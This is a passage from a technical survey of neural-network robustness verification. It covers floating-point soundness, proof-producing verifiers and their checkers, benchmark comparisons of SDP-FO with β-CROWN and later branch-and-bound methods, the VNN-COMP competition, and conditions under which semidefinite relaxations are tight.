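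To fix this, Murray computes a limit D on how far rounding can move the outputs anywhere in the ball, and certifies an image only if the lead is large enough to cover D as well. The new certifier rejected every certificate that the search had refuted. It lost little verified accuracy except on CIFAR-10, where extra measurements on a double-precision copy of the network recovered most of the loss. The theory is machine-checked in Rocq, but the certifier itself is an unverified Python program.

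The same idea should work for semidefinite certificates if f is required to be below −D instead of below zero. Murray's limit is for ℓ2 balls, but an ℓ∞ ball of radius ε in d dimensions fits inside an ℓ2 ball of radius ε√d. For CIFAR-10 with ε = 2/255, the ℓ2 radius is 0.43, about three times the one Murray used, so D would be larger. Murray tested only fully connected networks.

Rounding also depends on the order of operations, which can change between machines and even between runs. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) gives the example of 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ in double precision, which is 0 when evaluated from left to right with rounding down, but 1 if the subtraction comes first. A deployed network can therefore have several possible outputs for the same input. The paper proves that the bounds from interval arithmetic can exclude some of these outputs, even though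 they contain the real-valued result.

Szász and colleagues also built networks that detect features of the machine they run on, such as the order or precision of its operations, and change their behaviour accordingly. These networks misled every verifier the team tested. Verifying in higher precision does not help, because the attack exploits the difference between the real-valued network and the deployed one. The attacker must control the weights and know the machine, so the risk is mainly with networks from untrusted suppliers. An allowance like D would have to hold for every order of operations the machine might use.

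Another approach is to verify the program that runs the network, including its floating-point operations. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) examines general-purpose software verifiers that could do this. These tools do not scale well to large networks, so their users often go back to an idealised model or test the program instead. Szász and colleagues mention fixed-point arithmetic as an alternative because its rounding error can be bounded, which makes practically sound verification possible.

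### Proof trees and their checkers

Exact search methods can also produce certificates. *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (Isac, Barrett and colleagues, 2022) adds them to Marabou, a verifier that combines linear programming with case splits. Marabou looks for an input that violates the property, and any such input is itself proof of the violation. If there is none, Marabou returns a tree whose branches are the on/off cases it considered, with a vector of weights at each leaf. The weights combine the network's linear equations into one equation that cannot hold within the variables' bounds. This uses the Farkas lemma, which plays the same role for linear systems as weak duality does here.

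*A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification* (Desmartin, Isac and colleagues, 2024) gives a small example. The inputs x₁ and x₂ lie between 0 and 1, the neurons are f₁ = ReLU(2x₁ + x₂) and f₂ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁), and the output is y = 2f₂ − f₁. The goal is to prove that y never lies between 4 and 5. The proof tree has two leaves, one where f₂ is off and one where it is on, and both can use the equation 2f₂ − f₁ − y = 0. If f₂ is off, the left-hand side is at most 0 − 0 − 4 = −4. If f₂ is on, f₂ is at most 1, so the left-hand side is at most 2 − 0 − 4 = −2. The left-hand side is therefore never zero, so no input violates the property.

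A program checks a tree by confirming that each split covers both cases and computing a linear combination at each leaf. It never divides, which helps limit rounding errors. If numerical error led Marabou to wrongly declare a property proved, the check fails at some leaf.

Semidefinite certificates are harder to check because they require testing whether a large matrix is positive semidefinite. Their size is predictable, though, whereas a proof tree can have exponentially many leaves. Isac and colleagues note that a way to keep such proofs always short would show that NP equals coNP, which would settle a major open problem in complexity theory. SDP-FO avoids this difficulty only because it is incomplete. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) examines the size of Marabou's proofs, starting from the observation that one property can have many different proofs.

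Marabou's own checker is a C++ program that uses floating-point arithmetic, so it could have bugs too. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) explains why researchers prefer to verify the checker instead of the verifier. Verifiers are large programs optimised for speed and are usually impractical to prove correct, whereas a checker can be small.

Desmartin and colleagues wrote such a checker in Imandra, a programming language with a built-in prover. The checker computes with numbers of unlimited precision. They proved that any leaf it accepts rules out a violation, that the on/off splits cover every case, and that the eight rules Marabou uses to tighten bounds are correct. They left the proof combining these results into one theorem about whole trees for later. On 90 queries about a robot's navigation network, the new checker averaged about 106 seconds, compared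 with 0.05 seconds for the C++ checker. They attribute much of the difference to data structures chosen to make the proofs easier.

Checking semidefinite certificates with unlimited precision would probably be even slower. The fractions in an exact factorisation grow longer as the elimination proceeds, and a network with 10,000 activations needs more than 10¹¹ operations. A practical verified checker would more likely use floating-point numbers with a proven limit on the rounding error.

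### The formally verified solver

*Formally Verified Semidefinite Programming* takes the opposite approach and verifies the solver. Its main theorem is that if the solver stops after meeting its accuracy standard, the result nearly satisfies the optimality conditions, which require that the primal matrix and the multipliers both be feasible and that their objective values agree. The matrix also approximately satisfies the user's original constraints. The proof takes almost 18,000 lines of Verus, a verification tool for Rust. It doesn't show that the solver converges or that it can't crash, and the paper reports no running times.

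The proof treats every floating-point operation as exact, so 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ equals 1 in any order, and the theorem does not cover rounding errors. The paper defends this choice by arguing that error analysis would obscure the mathematical behaviour of the code. It also objects that checking a certificate validates only one output, not the program. That is enough for network verification, because the user wants to know whether one particular bound is true. A nearly optimal solution is less useful, since the eigenvalue shift magnifies small errors.

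The solver's eigenvalue routine may be more useful here than the solver as a whole. It appears to be the first verified program for the spectral decomposition of real symmetric matrices. It applies rotations until every off-diagonal entry is below a tolerance, and the size of the remaining entries limits the error in the eigenvalues. For a matrix of 10,001 rows whose diagonal entries stay below 1 in absolute value, that limit is about 10⁴ times the tolerance, and the resulting error in the bound is up to 5 × 10⁷ times the tolerance. Keeping the error in the bound below 0.01 would require a tolerance of 2 × 10⁻¹⁰, which is well within the range of double precision. But the routine stores the full matrix, and its output could not support a certificate until someone added the missing rounding analysis.

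## Results on networks not trained for verification

Dathathri and colleagues tried SDP-FO on fifteen image classifiers and one network that generates images. Only two of the classifiers were trained in a way meant to make verification easier. Later groups adopted seven of the classifiers as a standard test, so readers can compare SDP-FO with later methods.

### The networks and the main results

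Five of the classifiers are fully connected networks for MNIST digits, with about 1,000 activations each. Three are from the 2018 experiment. The other two have two hidden layers of 100 neurons and come from a study of linear relaxations by Salman and colleagues.

The other ten are convolutional networks of two sizes. CNN-A has two convolutional layers, with 16 and 32 filters, followed by a layer of 100 neurons. It has about 200,000 parameters and 10,000 activations. CNN-B has the same structure but with 32 and 128 filters and 250 neurons, for a total of about 2 million parameters and 20,000 activations. Both are about ten times larger than any verification-agnostic network that earlier methods could handle, though still small by modern standards.

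The networks' names show how they were trained. "Nor" means ordinary training on unaltered images, "Adv" means adversarial training, and "Mix" means training with the ordinary and adversarial losses weighted equally. For CIFAR-10, the adversarial examples usually had a radius of 2.2/255, slightly more than the 2/255 used for certification. The ending "-4" marks networks trained at 4.4/255.

The main results, in per cent of the same 500 test images, are:

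| Network | Radius | Clean accuracy | PGD limit | SDP-FO | LP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, trained with the gradient bound | 0.1 | 97.6 | 86.4 | 85.2 | 39.5 |
| MNIST, trained against an LP relaxation | 0.1 | 92.8 | 81.2 | 80.2 | 79.4 |
| MNIST MLP-Adv | 0.1 | 98.4 | 93.4 | 91.0 | 26.6 |
| MNIST MLP-Adv-B | 0.1 | 96.8 | 84.0 | 79.2 | 33.2 |
| MNIST MLP-Nor | 0.05 | 98.0 | 46.6 | 28.0 | 1.8 |
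| MNIST CNN-A-Adv | 0.1 | 99.1 | 95.2 | 87.8 | 0.4 |
| CIFAR-10 CNN-A-Mix | 2/255 | 74.2 | 53.0 | 39.6 | 5.8 |
| CIFAR-10 CNN-A-Mix-4 | 2/255 | 67.8 | 55.6 | 47.8 | 26.8 |
| CIFAR-10 CNN-B-Adv | 2/255 | 80.3 | 64.0 | 32.8 | 2.2 |
| CIFAR-10 CNN-B-Adv-4 | 2/255 | 72.0 | 62.0 | 46.0 | 20.4 |

SDP-FO verifies more images than the LP relaxation on every network, and the difference is smallest on the network trained against an LP relaxation. It also verifies more images than exact search with a mixed-integer solver, which had verified 34.4% of images on MLP-Adv-B and 6.0% on MLP-Nor.

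SDP-FO comes much closer to the PGD limit on some networks than on others. It certifies 92% of the images that withstand PGD on the MNIST version of CNN-A, 75% on CNN-A-Mix, and only 51% on CNN-B-Adv. Network size partly explains the difference, and in preliminary experiments the gap to the PGD limit grew further on larger networks. Training also matters, since SDP-FO certifies 74% of the images that withstand PGD on CNN-B-Adv-4, which is the same size as CNN-B-Adv.

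Verifying one specification on a P100, a graphics processor from 2016, took up to about 15 minutes for the fully connected networks and up to 3 hours for the convolutional ones, though most runs ended sooner. Each image has nine specifications, one for each wrong class, so a single image could take 27 hours for a convolutional network.

The LP column makes linear methods look weaker than they are. CROWN is a special case of the LP relaxation, so it can never prove more than the LP if both use the same activation bounds. But *Beta-CROWN* (2021), which introduced a faster verifier, reports that CROWN verified 21.5% of 200 test images on CNN-B-Adv and 23.5% on CNN-A-Mix, compared with 2.2% and 5.8% for the LP baseline. These differences are too large to be explained by the choice of images. The baseline must have used looser activation bounds, probably from interval arithmetic, whereas SDP-FO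 started from CROWN's bounds. The semidefinite relaxation still proves more than CROWN on these two networks, but its lead is about 11 and 16 percentage points, compared with 31 and 34 over the LP baseline.

### Degrees of agnosticism

All the convolutional networks are verification-agnostic, but some are much easier to verify than others.

Doubling the training radius makes a network easier to certify at 2/255. For CNN-B-Adv, verified accuracy rises from 2.2% to 20.4% with the LP and from 32.8% to 46.0% with SDP-FO, while accuracy under PGD falls slightly and clean accuracy falls from 80.3% to 72.0%. CNN-A-Mix shows the same pattern. It loses about six points of clean accuracy and gains 21 points of verified accuracy with the LP and eight with SDP-FO. This is probably because a network trained to give stable answers over a larger ball has fewer neurons that switch on or off inside the smaller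 one. The LP relaxation is exact for neurons that do not switch.

SDP-FO loses nearly all its advantage over the LP on CNN-A-Adv-4, which had purely adversarial training at the larger radius. The LP verifies 38.9% of images and SDP-FO 40.0%, with a PGD limit of 49.4%. The LP was tested on the first 1,000 test images, but SDP-FO on only the first 100. The standard error of the SDP-FO result is therefore about five points, so the two methods are effectively tied. This network classifies only 56.4% of unaltered images correctly, compared with 68.7% for CNN-A-Adv, which had the same training at the smaller radius.

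It is unclear how much the larger radius helped the LP here. For CNN-A-Adv, the paper gives 39.6% for SDP-FO and 5.8% for the LP, the same figures as for CNN-A-Mix. A sample of 100 images can't give 39.6%, so either the sample was larger than stated or someone copied the wrong row. The CROWN results in *Beta-CROWN* make a copying error more likely. CROWN verifies 35.5% of images on CNN-A-Adv but 23.5% on CNN-A-Mix, so the LP would probably not give the same result on both. CROWN verifies 41.5% on CNN-A-Adv-4, which suggests that the larger radius helped linear methods by a few points here, not by 33.

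Dathathri and colleagues found that adding ordinary loss to adversarial training made networks harder to verify with every method they tried. The version of CNN-A with mixed training classifies 56.7% of unaltered images correctly, compared with 46.9% for the version with purely adversarial training. At a certification radius of 8/255, SDP-FO verifies only 9.0% of images on the first and 18.0% on the second, while the upper bounds from PGD attacks are much closer together, at 26.4% and 30.6%.

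The only classifier with no robustness training was the small MNIST network MLP-Nor. Even at half the usual radius, PGD found a counterexample for more than half of the images. A verifier can't prove much about a network that isn't robust, so most of the networks tested had been trained for robustness.

### A quadratic specification for an autoencoder

In the last experiment of the 2020 paper, Dathathri and colleagues verified the decoder of a variational autoencoder for MNIST. The encoder in such a model compresses an image into a few hidden variables and gives a mean and a standard deviation for each. The decoder turns values of these variables back into an image. The decoder they verified is a convolutional network with about 10,000 activations.

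For a given image s, each hidden variable may differ from its mean by up to α standard deviations. The property requires the decoder's output to stay close to s for all such values. With x_L for the decoder's output, the specification is

φ(x) = ‖s − x_L‖² − τ ≤ 0.

Dathathri and colleagues set the threshold τ to 40.97, the median squared distance from an image to the nearest image of a different digit. This allows a typical error of about 0.23 in each of the 784 pixels, on a scale from 0 to 1. For half of the images, a real example of another digit lies within the threshold, so a certificate does not prove that the output still shows the same digit.

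SDP-FO can use this quadratic specification unchanged. The baseline was interval bound propagation, which finds a range for each pixel, takes the end farther from the original value, and adds up the squared differences. This assumes every pixel can reach its worst value at the same time. The semidefinite relaxation limits how far the pixels can all move at once.

On 100 images, interval bounds proved the property for half at α ≈ 0.01, while SDP-FO still proved it for half at α ≈ 0.5, a range about 50 times as wide. Up to α = 0.1, SDP-FO's results closely matched the upper limit from PGD. Verification took up to seven hours per image.

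The factor of 50 is partly due to a weak baseline, since interval arithmetic is the loosest method in common use and the experiment did not include CROWN or an LP. Half a standard deviation is also a modest range, because a normally distributed variable falls inside it only 38% of the time. The experiment covers only a generator, not the combination of generator and classifier that motivated it.

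### Later verifiers on the same networks

Later groups adopted seven networks: the six CIFAR-10 networks tested at 2/255 and a version of CNN-A trained and tested on MNIST at a radius of 0.3. The MNIST results at 0.1, including the increase from 0.4% to 87.8%, are not part of this comparison.

PRIMA, which Müller and colleagues published in 2021, is a linear relaxation that constrains several ReLUs jointly. Like the semidefinite relaxation, it can therefore account for some dependencies between neurons.

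β-CROWN, from the same year, uses bound propagation inside branch and bound. Ordinary CROWN cannot make full use of a split. If the search assumes that a neuron is off, CROWN sets its output to zero but ignores what this implies about the input. β-CROWN adds the implied inequality to the bound with a multiplier β ≥ 0. Take two inputs between −1 and 1, and suppose bound propagation has produced the upper bound 2x₁ + x₂, which can be as large as 3. In the case where a neuron with input x₁ + x₂ is off, x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0, so subtracting β(x₁ + x₂) cannot make the bound invalid. With β = 1 the bound becomes x₁, which is at most 1, and that is the true maximum of 2x₁ + x₂ in this case. As with the multipliers in SDP-FO, every non-negative β gives a valid bound, so the program can improve β by gradient steps and stop at any time.

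GCP-CROWN (2022) adds cutting planes, which are extra linear inequalities that rule out false solutions of the relaxation. These cuts come from a mixed-integer solver, which limits the method to fairly small networks. BICCOS, introduced in *Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes* (2025), derives its cuts from the branch-and-bound search. For example, if the search has proved that no counterexample has neurons 1 and 2 both on, then any counterexample must satisfy δ₁ + δ₂ ≤ 1, where δ is 1 for a neuron that is on and 0 for one that is off.

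Such a cut is useless elsewhere in the same search tree, because the other branches already satisfy it. BICCOS therefore tries to shorten each cut by dropping splits that contributed little and checking that the proof still works without them. It also starts several search trees with different splits, so that a cut found in one can close branches in another.

The newest ℓ∞ results on these networks seem to be in *Clip-and-Verify* (2025), which uses the linear inequalities from each split to shrink the input box and tighten the activation bounds. It works with β-CROWN, GCP-CROWN or BICCOS.

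The table gives verified accuracy in per cent, with the average time per image in brackets. All results except those for SDP-FO come from 200 test images. The figures for PRIMA and β-CROWN are from *Beta-CROWN*, and those for GCP-CROWN are from a new run by the BICCOS team. The last column shows results for Clip-and-Verify combined with BICCOS.

| Network | PGD limit | SDP-FO | PRIMA | β-CROWN | GCP-CROWN | BICCOS | Clip-and-Verify |
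|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST CNN-A-Adv | 76.5 | 43.4 | 44.5 (136 s) | 70.5 (21 s) | 70.5 (7 s) | 75.5 (13 s) | 76.0 (6 s) |
| CNN-A-Adv | 50.0 | 39.6 | 41.5 (5 s) | 44.0 (6 s) | 48.5 (5 s) | 49.0 (4 s) | 48.5 (3 s) |
| CNN-A-Adv-4 | 49.5 | 40.0 | 45.0 (5 s) | 46.0 (6 s) | 48.0 (1 s) | 48.5 (2 s) | 48.5 (1 s) |
| CNN-A-Mix | 53.0 | 39.6 | 37.5 (34 s) | 41.5 (50 s) | 47.5 (10 s) | 48.5 (10 s) | 48.0 (7 s) |
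| CNN-A-Mix-4 | 57.5 | 47.8 | 48.5 (7 s) | 50.5 (6 s) | 54.5 (4 s) | 56.0 (5 s) | 56.5 (5 s) |
| CNN-B-Adv | 65.0 | 32.8 | 38.0 (344 s) | 46.5 (32 s) | 49.0 (10 s) | 54.5 (18 s) | 51.5 (8 s) |
| CNN-B-Adv-4 | 63.5 | 46.0 | 53.5 (44 s) | 54.0 (12 s) | 58.5 (8 s) | 62.0 (10 s) | 60.5 (6 s) |

The times were measured on different machines, so small differences mean little. SDP-FO's time is missing because the β-CROWN team could only estimate it as more than 20 hours per image. The team quoted SDP-FO's published accuracies because running it on all 200 images would have taken about 5,400 hours on one graphics processor.

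Within a year, β-CROWN had overtaken SDP-FO on all seven networks and was at least about a thousand times faster. The two methods were tested on different images, so small leads, such as two points on CNN-A-Mix, don't mean much, but the leads of 27 points on the MNIST network and 14 on CNN-B-Adv do. The β-CROWN team also compared the methods' bounds directly on 100 random images for each of these last two networks, using the highest-scoring wrong class. β-CROWN's bound was tighter for every image, after 3 minutes of computing compared with an average of 178 for SDP-FO.

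PRIMA's results may be more surprising because PRIMA does not search. It proves at least as much as SDP-FO on every network except CNN-A-Mix, in under six minutes per image. Linear constraints can therefore achieve much of what SDP-FO gained over the LP relaxation, as long as each constraint covers several neurons.

By 2025, branch and bound could decide nearly every image on some of these networks. BICCOS leaves only two of the 200 images undecided on CNN-A-Adv and 21 on CNN-B-Adv. For CNN-B-Adv, the BICCOS paper reports verifying 54.5% of the images, or 52.0% with a basic version that doesn't use multiple search trees. *Clip-and-Verify* reports only 51.0% for BICCOS, possibly because of different settings. Adding clipping raised that to 51.5%, a gain of one image. On these networks, clipping mainly saves time. It cut β-CROWN's average time on CNN-A-Adv from 5.3 seconds to 1.4.

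### Why search with linear bounds won

For each case, β-CROWN uses a type of relaxation that is no tighter than the LP relaxation, which is much looser than the semidefinite one on most of these networks. It makes up for this by examining many cases, since computing a bound takes little more computation than a backward pass through the network, and a GPU can process many cases at once.

Each split also eliminates one neuron's relaxation error. In the two-neuron example with ε = 1, splitting on both neurons lowers the linear bound from 3 to the true maximum of 2, whereas SDP-FO cannot go below its relaxation's optimum of about 2.41. Branch and bound keeps improving its bound with time, at least until the number of cases becomes too large.

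β-CROWN has another advantage, which does not depend on splitting. SDP-FO computes the activation bounds once and keeps them fixed. β-CROWN adjusts them during the search along with the final bound, and tighter activation bounds make every later relaxation tighter. The *Beta-CROWN* paper proves that with fixed activation bounds the method can at best match the LP with the same splits. With adjustable bounds it can do better.

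A semidefinite relaxation could in principle also be used inside branch and bound, but SDP-FO takes hours per bound, so it could examine only a handful of cases. In *GEAR*, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe linear bound propagation as orders of magnitude faster than verifiers built on LP, semidefinite or mixed-integer solvers. Several of these researchers develop α,β-CROWN, which includes β-CROWN and BICCOS, so they are not neutral, but the times above support their claim for SDP-FO.

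The search does make certificates longer, because a branch-and-bound proof needs a set of multipliers for every case it closes. Anyone who wants to check the proof without trusting the verifier must store and recheck every set. On another benchmark of three CIFAR-10 networks, β-CROWN examined an average of 41 branches per property on the easiest network and about 208,000 on the hardest.

These successes also don't extend to every agnostic network. On De Palma's adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, which has higher clean accuracy than any of the CIFAR-10 networks above, a branch-and-bound tool verified only 1.2% of the test images. The *Beta-CROWN* paper states that all verifiers of this type are limited to fairly small models. When the perturbation is an ℓ2 ball, they also verify far fewer images on networks of this family than methods that put semidefinite bounds inside bound propagation,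 such as *SDP-CROWN* (2025) and *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification* (2026).

### Semidefinite methods in the verification competition

The International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP) has compared verifiers every year since 2020. Teams submit their tools, and the organisers run them on cloud machines of equal cost. According to Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, a tool earns 10 points for each correct proof or counterexample and loses 150 for each wrong answer.

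Seven tools finished the 2025 competition. α,β-CROWN won with an entry that already included Clip-and-Verify. NeuralSAT, which came second, combines case splits with a technique from logic solvers that learns from failed branches. PyRAT and CORA, in third and fourth place, enclose the possible activations in zonotopes, which are boxes sheared and stretched by linear maps. NNV and nnenum came next and use star sets, another kind of linear enclosure. None of these six teams mentions semidefinite programming in its tool description. SobolBox came last.

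The rules would have made it almost impossible for SDP-FO to compete. Whoever proposes a benchmark sets a time limit for each problem, and these limits can total at most six hours. SDP-FO takes three hours per specification on a convolutional network, so it could attempt only two, and certifying one image against nine wrong classes requires nine. A low ranking or no entry therefore shows that semidefinite solvers are slow, but not that their bounds are loose.

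Wooding (2026) announced in *VNN-COMP'26 Call for Participation* that the next competition would be held in Lisbon on 24 and 25 July 2026. A report on its results does not seem to have appeared yet.

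## Where the semidefinite bound loses tightness

When an image withstands PGD but SDP-FO fails to certify it, the fault can lie with the solver, the relaxation or the attack. Let f be the bound that SDP-FO reaches, r the exact optimum of the relaxation, φ\* the true maximum and φₐ the value that PGD finds. Then

f − φₐ = (f − r) + (r − φ\*) + (φ\* − φₐ),

and no term is negative. The optimisation gap f − r would disappear with a perfect solver. The relaxation gap r − φ\* would remain, because it belongs to the relaxation itself. The last term is the amount by which the attack falls short of the worst case.

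### Measuring the parts

On a small network, an interior-point solver can compute r almost exactly. Dathathri and colleagues did this for ten random images on MLP-Adv, the adversarially trained MNIST network with 1,134 activations. For each image, they used the wrong class that came closest to winning under PGD. The optimisation gap averaged 0.10 (standard deviation 0.07), and the distance from the relaxation's optimum to the PGD value averaged 0.80 (standard deviation 0.22). Because φ\* is unknown for these images, some of the 0.80 may come from PGD falling short of φ\* rather than from the relaxation.

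Giving up the interior-point solver therefore loosened the bound only slightly on this network. The solver accounted for about a ninth of the total distance, and an error of 0.10 changes whether an image is certified only if the relaxation's optimum lies within 0.10 of zero. The remaining 0.80 matters more, because among the images that the relaxation failed to certify in the 2018 experiment on the same network, the correct class led by an average of only 1.2 after the attack.

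It is unclear whether the same holds for larger networks. On CNN-A-Mix, the CIFAR-10 network with about 10,000 activations, the total distance averaged 0.60, but nobody has split this figure because no interior-point solver can handle a network of that size. The figure also can't be compared directly with the 0.90 on MLP-Adv, because the scale of the class scores differs between networks.

The solver's task gets harder as networks grow, because the penalty for a negative eigenvalue is proportional to N + 1. Dathathri and colleagues acknowledge that the gap between their bound and the PGD result widens with network size, and they leave open whether a better formulation or a better optimiser would narrow it. Their remark that optimisation is typically not an issue is based on the ten MNIST images.

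The two gaps could be separated without an interior-point solver. Any feasible matrix P for the relaxation gives a lower bound on r, so a good one would show how far SDP-FO is from the optimum. SDP-FO does not produce such a matrix because it works only with multipliers.

### The effect of activation bounds

Part of the relaxation gap comes from the activation bounds, which are fixed inputs to the solver. In terms of means and variances, the relaxation would be exact if every variance were zero, because each activation would then have a single value. For an activation between 0 and u with mean m, the constraint limits the variance to m(u − m). This is at most u²/4, so halving u quarters the largest possible variance.

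The bounds also determine how far a neuron's output can overshoot its true value. If a neuron's input ranges from s < 0 to t > 0 and has mean 0, the sphere inequality allows an output of up to √(−st)/2, although the true output at 0 is 0. Halving both s and t halves this maximum.

CROWN's bounds explain most of the improvement on MLP-Adv since 2018. Dathathri and colleagues verified 83.0% of the images with interval arithmetic and 91.2% with CROWN (their main table gives 91.0%, one image fewer out of 500). PGD attacks put the upper limit at 93.4%, so switching to CROWN verified about four fifths of the images that interval arithmetic had left undecided. The comparison with the interior-point solver used the 2018 relaxation, so the 0.80 probably overstates the relaxation gap in the main experiments, which started from CROWN's bounds.

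Using CROWN's bounds improves SDP-FO and adds little to its running time, because CROWN takes seconds and SDP-FO takes minutes or hours. But CROWN is a linear method whose bounds get looser from layer to layer, and SDP-FO never updates them. In a deep network, the semidefinite relaxation of the last layers therefore starts from ranges that are already too wide.

### When the relaxation is exact

Zhang studied a related problem to find out when the relaxation loses nothing. Given an input x̂ and a target output ẑ, the problem is to find the input closest to x̂, in Euclidean distance, whose output lies within ρ of ẑ:

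minimise ‖x − x̂‖ subject to ‖f(x) − ẑ‖ ≤ ρ,

where f(x) here means the activations of the last hidden layer. Zhang counts the relaxation as tight only if its solution has rank one and is unique.

For a single neuron, f(x) = ReLU(x), the relaxation is tight if and only if

ρ ≥ |ẑ| or ρ < ẑ/(1 − min{0, x̂/ẑ}).

With ẑ = 1 and x̂ = −1, the relaxation is loose for 0.5 ≤ ρ < 1. At ρ = 0.75, the output must be at least 0.25, so the closest input to x̂ is 0.25, at a distance of 1.25. The relaxation gives a distance of only about 1.15.

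The vector picture explains the difference. The output's sphere, with centre **x**/2 and radius ‖**x**‖/2, comes within ρ of the target ẑ**e** if

‖ẑ**e** − **x**/2‖ − ‖**x**/2‖ ≤ ρ.

The left-hand side is the difference between the distances from **x**/2 to two fixed points, and the points where this difference is constant form a hyperbola. The relaxation finds the point in this region closest to x̂**e**. It is tight exactly when that point lies on the hyperbola's axis, the line through **e**. In the example, the closest point has length 0.75 and a component of −0.125 along **e**. A scalar input of −0.125 would switch the neuron off, but this vector, which is not parallel to **e**, still gives an output close enough to the target.

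For one hidden layer, f(x) = ReLU(Wx), Zhang proves that the relaxation is tight if ρ ≥ ‖f(x̂) − ẑ‖, which is trivial because x̂ then already meets the constraint. It is also tight if both

ρ < ẑₘᵢₙ/(2(1 + κ)) and ‖Wx̂ − ẑ‖∞ < ẑₘᵢₙ²/(2ρκ),

where ẑₘᵢₙ is the smallest entry of ẑ and κ = ‖W‖²‖(WWᵀ)⁻¹‖∞. These conditions are sufficient but not necessary.

These conditions are also restrictive. Every entry of the target must be positive, and ρ must be less than half the smallest entry, so every neuron is active at any output that meets the constraint. The matrix WWᵀ must also be invertible, which is impossible if the layer has more neurons than inputs. The CIFAR-10 version of CNN-A fails this condition in its first layer, which has at least 3,600 neurons for 3,072 inputs.

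The theorem is also of limited use for certifying robustness, which requires a lower bound on the distance to the nearest misclassified input. Zhang's problem becomes the usual problem of finding that distance only in the limit as ρ goes to infinity and the target recedes. At a finite ρ, a tight relaxation finds a real adversarial example, which gives an upper bound on the distance. Zhang reports that the relaxation is often loose for the usual problem.

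With several hidden layers, the semidefinite bound is usually loose even for the restricted problem, and Zhang guarantees tightness only in the trivial case where x̂ already meets the constraint. The likely reason is the overshoot described earlier, since the second hidden layer can receive outputs from the first that lean away from **e**.

Azuma and colleagues took up the same question in 2025 for DeepSDP, which bounds the outputs that a given set of inputs can produce. They give tightness conditions for three cases, all with a safe set bounded by linear inequalities on the output:

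- a single neuron whose input ranges over a closed interval
- one hidden layer whose inputs fill an ellipsoid
- one hidden layer whose inputs fill a box, if the weight matrix is diagonal

A diagonal weight matrix gives each neuron its own input, so the third case reduces to many copies of the first. These cases do not include an ordinary layer on a box, the standard setting for ℓ∞ robustness. Tightness cannot be guaranteed for all such layers, because the two-neuron example is one of them, and its semidefinite bound is 2.41 while the true maximum is 2.

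Even for one neuron, the relaxation's tightness can depend on the safe set constraining only the output. Suppose the neuron's input a ranges from −1 to 3. The relaxation gives the correct maximum of 3 for the output z, but it gives 0.875 for z − ¾a, whose true maximum is 0.75. Later layers of a network can easily form such combinations of input and output, since a neuron that is always on passes its input through unchanged.

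### Higher-order relaxations

The semidefinite relaxation is the lowest level of a hierarchy of sum-of-squares relaxations. To prove that a number γ is an upper bound on φ, these relaxations write γ − φ(x) as a sum of squares of polynomials, plus other sums of squares multiplied by the inequality constraints, plus arbitrary polynomials multiplied by the equality constraints. Any such expression is non-negative wherever the constraints hold. At order ω of the hierarchy, every term has degree at most 2ω. Under standard conditions, the bound approaches the true maximum as ω increases.

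At order 2, the matrix has one row for every product of up to two activations. For MLP-Adv, this increases the number of rows from 1,135 to about 645,000, and storing half of the symmetric matrix would take 1.7 terabytes of memory.

Azuma, Kim and Yamashita (2026), in *Order-2 Tightness of Block-Sparse SOS Relaxations for One-Layer ReLU Network Verification*, look for networks on which order 2 is exact and small blocks can replace the large matrix. They consider one hidden layer, a box of inputs and a linear specification. After removing the neurons that never switch, they draw a graph with a vertex for each remaining neuron and an edge between any two that share an input. They prove that the order-2 relaxation is tight if:

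- each neuron shares inputs with at most one other
- the shared inputs affect both neurons of a pair through the same weighted sum, up to a constant factor
- whatever the shared inputs are, each neuron's private inputs can still switch it on or off
- each pair's part of the objective can be written in terms of the shared sum and the two neurons' inputs and outputs

With inputs between −1 and 1, the pair ReLU(x₁ + x₃/2) and ReLU(x₂ − x₃/2) satisfies the first three conditions. The shared input x₃ changes each ReLU's input by at most ½, so x₁ and x₂ can always outweigh it. The proof certifies each pair separately and then adds the certificates.

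The two neurons in the running example do not meet the theorem's condition, because they have no private inputs and combine their two shared inputs in different ways. A fully connected layer with no zero weights also fails the condition whenever at least two of its neurons can switch, since neither has a private input. In the 2018 networks, far more than two neurons could switch. The theorem is the first exactness result in this line of work for neurons that interact, but it does not yet apply to networks like those that SDP-FO certified.

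### Constraints that tighten the relaxation

A more practical way to tighten the bound is to add constraints that every real run of the network satisfies. These constraints keep the method sound, and they tighten the bound if they exclude the matrix where the relaxation reaches its optimum.

The upper side of the LP triangle, which the semidefinite relaxation does not imply, would take the least computation to add. For the neuron with inputs from −1 to 3, this constraint is z ≤ ¾(a + 1), which lowers the bound on z − ¾a from 0.875 to its true maximum, 0.75. It adds one linear constraint per neuron, so SDP-FO would need only one more multiplier for each. However, it does not tighten the bound in the two-neuron example, because each output has a mean of 1.21 at the relaxation's optimum and the triangle allows up to 1.5.

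Lan, Zheng and Lomuscio (2022) went further in *Tight Neural Network Verification via Semidefinite Relaxations and Linear Reformulations* by multiplying linear constraints together. If two linear expressions are both non-negative, so is their product, and the product is linear in the entries of P. In the two-neuron example, 1 + x₂ ≥ 0 and z₁ − a₁ ≥ 0, so

(1 + x₂)(z₁ − a₁) ≥ 0.

The relaxation's optimal matrix violates this constraint because z₁ − a₁ has a mean of 0.21 and its product with x₂ has a mean of −0.5, which sum to −0.29. By symmetry, (1 − x₂)(z₂ − a₂) ≥ 0 fails too. Adding just these two constraints lowers the bound from 2.41 to √10 − 1, or about 2.16.

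If each of 10,000 activations has four linear constraints, there are about 800 million pairs of constraints, each with its own product. In SDP-FO, one multiplier per product would take 6.4 gigabytes, compared with 0.4 megabytes for the multipliers it uses now. Because there are so many products, Lan and colleagues add them gradually. A version of SDP-FO that kept only a few products per neuron would still use linear memory, but it would need a way to choose which products to keep.

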